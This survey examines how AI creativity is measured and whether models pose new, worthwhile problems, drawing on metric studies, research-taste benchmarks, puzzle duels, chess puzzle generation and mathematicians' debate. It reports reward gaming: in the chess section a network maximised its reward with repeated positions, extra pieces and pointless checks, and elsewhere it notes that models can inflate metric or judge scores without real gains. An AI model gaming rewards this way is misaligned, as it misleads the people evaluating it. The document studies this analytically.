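| Measure | Writing | Problem solving | Research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creativity Index (web overlap) | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
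| Perplexity | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Model judge | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Embedding distance between concepts | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

The embedding distance was an extra experiment with only 30 examples in each group, so the gaps it showed could all be due to chance. The fourth main measure detects common sentence patterns, such as a character's life that "takes a turn when" something happens. At least one appeared in 97% of the model-written plots and 77% of the human-written ones. In problem solving, the creative group used common patterns slightly more often.

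The Creativity Index did well only in writing, where unusual wording matters. In the other fields, people can describe a new idea in ordinary words. Even in writing, the index's success depends on its settings. With one collection of web text, the gap between human and model plots was 0.18 when the index used five-word sequences, and 0.05 when it averaged over sequences of five to eleven words.

Some of these failures may come from the labels. In one field "creative" meant written by a person, and in another it meant accepted by a conference, neither of which is quite the same as being creative. When annotators picked the more creative item from 30 pairs in each field, they agreed with the labels 73% of the time, so even a perfect measure of creativity would probably have failed to match some of them. But imperfect labels can't explain why perplexity barely separated the groups in any field.

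The model judge was the best measure overall, but it was inconsistent. On problem solving, about a fifth of its verdicts contradicted each other when the question changed from whether a solution was conventional to whether it was unconventional. When it judged the same item three times, it gave consistent answers in only 40% of cases. Lu and colleagues counted a plot as creative only if the judge rated both its logic and its originality at least 4 out of 5, and just 3 of the 150 human plots qualified.

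### Newer evaluators

Evaluators from 2026 agree with people more closely, though mostly on narrow tasks. Tan and colleagues had three annotators compare the range of ideas from pairs of models on 50 practical problems. Semantic entropy matched the majority judgment with a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Embedding similarity reached 0.49, and measures based on repeated words reached 0.34 to 0.37. Pairing three models on each problem gives 150 comparisons, so each kappa has a standard error of about 0.07. Semantic entropy's advantage over the word-based measures is probably real, but its advantage over embedding similarity may not be.

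Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Analysis-Judging*, present CreaEval, which scores creativity in two stages. One model reads a response and extracts evidence under each scoring heading. A judge model then scores the evidence without seeing the response, so that long or fluent writing doesn't sway it. The researchers tested CreaEval on 200 responses to an exercise from an international creativity competition, in which participants list the challenges in a future scenario, choose the most important one, and develop a solution.

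CreaEval's agreement with human scores averaged 0.64, measured by a form of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Models that scored the responses directly averaged 0.24, and a model trained on human scores averaged 0.47. The 0.64 average includes easy tasks, such as checking whether participants applied their own criteria correctly, where CreaEval reached 0.94.

The scores for choosing a problem are the most relevant to task creation. When models scored the chosen problem directly, their agreement with human raters was practically chance, at 0.04 for how focused the problem was and 0.03 for how adequate it was. CreaEval raised these figures to 0.55 and 0.48. Judging a choice of problem is therefore possible to some extent, but not by simply asking a model for a score.

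Training a judge on expert opinions can also help. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists of ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Leading models agreed only weakly with the scientists. A smaller model trained on the ratings agreed up to 27% better, close to the consistency of human peer reviewers.

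### Can models judge research proposals?

A model that could recognize good research questions could provide the measure of worth that duels lack. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested for this ability in August with proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

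At first, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement was 68% among the revised scores that researchers were strongly confident in. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs where a confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time.

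The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly in 60% of cases. If all 19 had guessed independently, the chance of at least one doing this well would be roughly 40%. However, Fable 5 scored 48% when it thought briefly, and it improved with more thinking both in this format and when it rated proposals one at a time, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The other 18 models scored within the range that guessing would usually produce.

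Some of the models' errors came from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. The test may also be too demanding for everyone involved. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal before the discussions, and a reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had the resources for a considered opinion.

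A judge's strictness can also depend heavily on its instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognize unsound research proposals. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 approved every proposal that experts considered sound but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound ones but approved only 74.4% of the sound ones. Someone using this model to score problems could make them look good or bad by choosing the prompt.

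### New compared with what, and valuable to whom?

Even with better judges, any measure of novelty needs something to compare with, and the choice can reverse the result. Wang, Huang and colleagues note that larger models look more creative when studies compare their output with web text, but less creative when studies compare a model's answers with each other. These results can both be true, because a model's answers may resemble each other while differing from existing text.

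Ideally, a model's output would be compared with its own training data, but most developers don't disclose what that data contains. The Pile is public, but it dates from 2020, so a puzzle copied from a 2023 blog post could count as new. A search of the Pile can therefore prove that something is old, but not that it is new.

The value of an idea depends on the community judging it. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations to measure value. It trains one model to predict which papers will have more impact and another to propose ideas that the first rates highly. *IdeaTaste* (2026) scores a model's research proposals by how closely they match what researchers in the same field published a year later. This method would give a low score to a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of.

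*IdeaTaste* checked this with a blind review. Experts gave the worst ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that most of these ideas were weak rather than missed opportunities. But the experts may share the tastes of the field whose papers set the standard. Evans found that scientists preferred ideas resembling their own and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was novel. A panel with these preferences could undervalue the most original problems.

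How much experts disagree depends on the field. The competitive programmers in Zhou and colleagues' study largely agreed on problem quality, while agreement among the safety researchers in *TASTE* began near chance. A contest about mathematics or programming may therefore have a firmer standard of value than one about research directions.

Finally, a model trained to score well on a fixed measure may raise its score without becoming more creative. Random letters, for example, would count as novel because they have high perplexity and no overlap with the web. Multiplying novelty by quality excludes them, but the score then depends on how well quality is tested. Wang, Huang and colleagues tried a range of methods for making models more creative and found that most increased novelty without consistently improving quality on the most unusual tasks. Similarly, if a model learns to please a judge,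 a high score from that judge is no longer independent evidence, so researchers would need to check the results with people or with a judge not used in training.

### The case for partial measures

These problems count against a single creativity score for all models and fields, but narrower measures can still be useful if they aren't treated as measures of creativity in general. The Creativity Index is good at detecting reused phrases in stories, and semantic entropy can show that a model keeps returning to one idea. *CreativeBench* can show that a model finds a new method when the obvious one is banned, at least if it reports novelty and correctness separately as well as their product.

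Separate measures can also reveal differences that an overall score would hide. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, November 2026) compared AI research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. Averaging the two abilities could have made the models look equal to the scholar.

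## Are the problems that models pose new and worth solving?

The 18 models in the revised tournament of *The Token Games* wrote 12,852 puzzles, which Henniger and Poesia have released with topic labels. The labels show what the models tend to write about, but not whether a puzzle is original or worth an expert's time. The best evidence on those questions comes from people who have judged problems made by other AI systems.

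### 3,607 topics

Henniger and Poesia had a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Nano, label the puzzles with short topic tags and then reviewed the tags for accuracy. They gave the model 39 example tags, but it could also make up its own, as broad as "number theory" or as narrow as "Chinese remainder theorem". The average puzzle got 5.58 tags.

The model used 3,607 different tags, but most puzzles share common topics. Modular arithmetic (calculating with remainders) is a topic in 49.0% of the puzzles, strings in 44.6%, and bit manipulation (changing a number's binary digits directly) in 27.4%. None of the most frequent tags is for a software engineering topic, while 85% of the puzzles have at least one tag for mathematics, cryptography or self-reference.

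Most tags are rare, with 2,918 of them (81%) appearing in five puzzles or fewer. They account for at most about a fifth of the roughly 72,000 labels, since 2,918 tags used five times each would make 14,590 labels.

The list also has more tags than real topics. It includes both "systems-of-equations" and "equation-system". Henniger and Poesia report the first as the most distinctive topic of GLM-5.2 and the second as a topic that only GLM-5.2 used. Three other models have special topics called "ord-chr", "ascii-ord-mapping" and "code-points", which seem to concern the numbers that stand for characters.

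Some of the models' preferences are clearly real. Bit manipulation is a topic of 80.7% of Gemini 3 Flash's puzzles, and number theory of 61.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all 11 puzzles about lambda calculus, a notation in which everything, including numbers, is a function. GPT-5.5 wrote all the puzzles about elliptic curve cryptography (Henniger and Poesia give the total as both 27 and 28).

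Other preferences are based on only a few puzzles. Grok 4.20's special topic, division by zero, appears in five or six of its 714 puzzles, and one of those is the impossible puzzle about −0.0. Because there are thousands of tags, almost any model will happen to use some rare tag more than the other models do.

Even an accurate count of topics would be weak evidence of originality. A number theory textbook can cover dozens of topics without containing a new result. New combinations of topics are also easy to produce. There are 575,757 ways to pick five of the 39 example tags, about 45 for every puzzle in the tournament, so a program that combined familiar topics at random would seldom repeat a combination. A narrow range of topics doesn't rule out originality either, since chess composers have found new ideas for centuries with the same few pieces.

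The proposer's prompt forbids repeating a puzzle from the same duel, but each model played 102 duels and could have opened all of them with the same puzzle. Comparing a model's 102 opening puzzles would show how many different ideas it produces when it starts afresh. Researchers would also have to search published puzzles to find out whether other people had already come up with those ideas.

### Layers and ideas

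GPT-5.5's puzzle about a password hidden behind thousands of rounds of HMAC has two more layers. The solver has to supply a whole number, which the code splits into prime factors. The code counts how often each of the first 24 primes occurs and reads the counts as character codes. It then applies ROT13, an old cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, and checks the resulting password, which has to be "passwordPASSWORDpassword". For example, the prime 2 has to occur 99 times, because 99 is the code for "c" and ROT13 turns "c" into "p".

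Once Claude Sonnet 4.6 had recognized the password, the rest was mechanical. A solver that didn't recognize it would gain nothing from understanding the two outer layers. GPT-5.5 could have left out either layer, or added a third, without making the puzzle much more or less interesting. But each layer adds a topic, so a puzzle like this can look varied when variety is measured by counting topic tags.

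In Gemini 3.1 Pro's puzzle, the solver must find a string that contains only letters and returns itself when Python runs it. These are the only two conditions, and they depend on each other. Such strings, called quines, normally need quotation marks or brackets, so the letters-only condition makes the task seem impossible until the solver thinks of the variable x. Without that condition, any ordinary quine would work and the answer would not be surprising.

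The second puzzle is better made but not necessarily new. Programmers have long considered it cheating for a quine to read its own source code, and the answer "x" is similar to that trick. The results of the two rounds don't show that the puzzle is new either, because the solvers differed in strength. The quine earned a point against GPT-4o, the weakest solver in the tournament, and the password puzzle earned none against a much stronger one.

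### Game shows and linguistics olympiads

Researchers have asked people to judge AI-made problems in several other fields. In *The Task Task* (Chu, Hu and Ullman, 2024), people and OpenAI's GPT-4 invented challenges for a game show, and online raters gave the two sets similar scores for creativity, originality, fun and difficulty.

GPT-4's challenges were usually shorter, and they connected concepts that were further apart in meaning. The raters still didn't find them more original, which is another reason not to treat distance between ideas as a measure of originality. Members of the public can reasonably judge what would be fun on a game show, but not whether a mathematics problem is new.

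In linguistics olympiads, school students solve puzzles that typically give some words or phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations and require students to work out the rules. Majmudar and Filatova (2025), in *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?*, had language models write such puzzles. Few linguists have experience designing them, and there are no formal criteria for quality, so Majmudar and Filatova asked olympiad participants to help work out how to evaluate the results. The researchers think automating puzzle writing could bring more people to linguistics, even if the puzzles are relatively simple.

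Majmudar and Filatova's experiments with existing puzzles reveal a problem with using a model as a test solver. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, beat the average student on most topics. But its perfect scores were mainly on easier puzzles about well-documented languages such as Italian, Japanese and Turkish, and they suspect that it relied on prior knowledge of these languages instead of the clues. It scored zero on a puzzle about Maonan, a language of southern China, which required using clues about different words for men and women.

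We can't use a model that already knows a language to check whether a puzzle about that language gives students enough information to solve it. Duels have a similar weakness, because a solver that recognizes the answer gets the same result as one that works it out.

### Chess puzzles and grandmasters

Google DeepMind's work on chess has the most detailed human judgements. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on about 4 million puzzles from the chess site Lichess. They then trained it further with a reward for positions in which only one move is good and that move is counter-intuitive. They measured counter-intuitiveness mainly by how deep a chess engine had to search before it found the move. The share of the network's positions that met both conditions rose from 0.22% to 2.5%.

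The network also earned the reward without making good puzzles. It produced the same high-scoring position repeatedly, added extra pieces such as a third black knight, and made positions harder for the engine to analyse by giving the defender plenty of pointless checks. Feng and colleagues had to add rules against repetition and unrealistic positions, and they concluded that a high reward doesn't guarantee a puzzle that people find creative.

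Eight strong players then rated ten puzzles from each of four sources, in random order, on a scale from 0 to 3. Two of the sets came from the AI systems. A program selected one, and the other came from a booklet that people had compiled from the best results.

| Source | Creativity | Fun | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI, chosen by people for the booklet | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.60 |
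| AI, chosen by a program | 2.10 | 1.96 | 2.59 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 2.41 |

Feng and colleagues report that the experts found the AI puzzles more creative than the ones from books. This is true only of the AI puzzles in the booklet, and chance could easily produce their lead of 0.09 points with so few puzzles and raters. Their lead of 0.34 points for fun is probably real. The book puzzles also had to pass the same computer checks as the AI puzzles, and those checks may have excluded some of the best human compositions.

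The booklet depended a good deal on human selection. The AI systems generated about 4 million positions, a program ranked them, and experienced players reviewed the top 50 for each theme. Without that help, the AI systems' puzzles scored below the books for creativity, but above the Lichess puzzles the systems were trained on. A proposer in a duel has to make this selection itself.

The ratings also show that difficulty is a poor measure of creativity. The booklet and Lichess puzzles were almost equally difficult, but they were furthest apart on both creativity and fun. A contest that scored only difficulty would have rated the two sets about the same.

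Three well-known chess authors then reviewed the booklet for *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025). They praised its originality but found some positions trivial or unrealistic, and thought the collection lacked the depth of traditional endgame studies. Grandmaster Jonathan Levitt wrote that the compositions were "not yet at a prize-winning level".

The three experts rarely agreed on which puzzles were best, but they all admired one in which White leaves both rooks open to capture and then moves the queen back to a corner. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler picked out a puzzle that combines two familiar themes. White turns a pawn into a knight instead of a queen, and the new knight threatens to checkmate a king trapped by its own pieces. Sadler had never seen the two themes together, which is good evidence of novelty because he has seen a great many chess puzzles.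 Boden calls this kind of creativity combining.

### If models think alike

A puzzle that depends on a surprising idea works only if the solver doesn't think of the same idea. In one of its lambda calculus puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for an expression of at most 48 characters that repeats an operation exactly 65,536 times. Its solution takes a function that does something twice and repeatedly applies it to itself, which gives $2^2 = 4$ repetitions, then $2^4 = 16$, and then $2^{16} = 65{,}536$. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer, character for character. The length limit helps explain the match, because the answer uses all 48 characters and few alternatives would fit.

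In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (August 2026), Patel, Crossman and colleagues examined whether models' answers have become more similar over time. They gave 68 models, released between March 2023 and July 2026, the Alternative Uses Task with ten everyday objects, along with 100 open-ended requests from real users. They then measured the embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, comparing only models that different companies released around the same time.

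On the Alternative Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the users' requests, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each company, and the trend was downward every time.

This repetition makes it unlikely that a few unusual models caused the result, but it doesn't test whether the result depends on the choice of objects, of which there were only ten. Patel and colleagues also treated each list of uses as a single text. If newer models write lists of similar length and layout, the lists' embeddings could move closer together even if the ideas are as varied as before. The researchers call the analysis preliminary and list prompt wording and answer length among the things still to check.

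If models are also becoming more alike in how they make puzzles, duels will become less decisive. Suppose the opponent always solves a puzzle when it finds the proposer's trick and fails half the time when it doesn't. If the share of puzzles where it finds the trick rises from 20% to 60%, the share it fails to solve falls from 40% to 20%.

If models became more alike, puzzles that don't depend on surprise would lose less of their difficulty than puzzles built on a clever idea. An opponent with exactly the same ideas as the proposer still can't reverse a hash, and it can still make a mistake in a long calculation. So proposers would have more reason to choose puzzles of this kind.

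The duels have so far provided little evidence of this problem. Henniger and Poesia found that models did no better on puzzles posed by models from their own company, but that comparison would miss any similarity that is equally strong across companies, which is the kind Patel and colleagues measured.

### What makes a problem worth solving

On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, the medallists argued that mathematics aims to advance people's "conceptual understanding and insight" as well as to solve problems. They warned that the mass production of AI proofs endangers the culture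 that makes this possible. A week later, the statement had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes the common view among mathematicians that solving problems has always been a proxy for understanding. The proxy worked well when only people could prove theorems, because someone who proved a hard one had usually understood something new. It works less well if a machine can produce a proof that nobody understands. Sanderson suggests giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as mathematicians have for new proofs.

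A duel's score is an even worse measure of understanding, because a proposer earns points when the solver learns nothing. Judges could read the proposers' private explanations to see whether a puzzle has an interesting idea behind it.

A good problem can be valuable even to someone who fails to solve it. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers didn't sign the statement, but Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, gives an example from his own childhood. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He looked at the differences between neighbouring cubes, and then at the differences between those differences:

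- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- First differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- Second differences: 12, 18, 24
- Third differences: 6, 6

He noticed that if you start with the $n$th powers and repeatedly take the differences between consecutive terms, you always reach the constant $n!$, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. He didn't prove the theorem, but he learned a lot from trying. Someone who fails to reverse a hash has usually learned nothing, yet a duel scores both failures the same way.

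Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued in a response on Proofs and Prompts that the medallists' objections will become less convincing over time. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that what counts as understanding has changed before, for example with computer-assisted proofs. It may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, as it has for some human proofs. If he is right, people may come to value some AI-made problems only after years of work on them, and no judge could recognize their worth on the day of a duel.

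Terence Tao, who also signed the statement, has called good mathematical problems a "non-renewable resource", according to Huxiu's *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026), a Chinese article about why AI progress is getting harder to measure. The article describes a good problem as hard but approachable, and adds that a field may need years of exploration to learn which questions are worth asking. If models could pose such problems, they would replenish the supply, which would matter far more than a better way to rank models.

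But the rules of a duel exclude most research questions. Henniger and Poesia point out that a programming puzzle can express an open problem, such as finding a new cycle in the Collatz sequence. In this sequence, you halve a number if it is even, and triple it and add one if it is odd. A few lines of code can check whether a number eventually returns to itself. A proposer would still lose a point for posing this puzzle without knowing a solution, however interesting the question was.

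### When researchers take up a machine's question

The AI result that came just before the medallists' statement answered a question that people had posed. To judge whether machines can pose questions worth solving, we need cases where researchers took up a question that came from a machine. This happened long before language models. In the 1980s, the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that made conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. One conjecture was that in any connected graph, the average distance between two points is at most the size of the largest set of points with no two joined by a line. Fan Chung proved it in 1988.

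The conjecture is short and easy to test on examples. With four points joined in a row, the average distance between two points is 10/6, or about 1.7, and the largest set of points with no two joined has two members. Graffiti had no proof, so under the rules of a duel it would have lost the point.

Hall and Myers's comparison suggests that models are still weak at choosing questions, at least in political science. In chess, experts have found AI-made problems that they think are worth developing further. Levitt thought one of the booklet's positions was very close to an endgame study, a composed position in which the solver must find the only way to win or draw. He suggested that a composer might add a move or two at the beginning, with a surprising sacrifice that leads to the AI's position.
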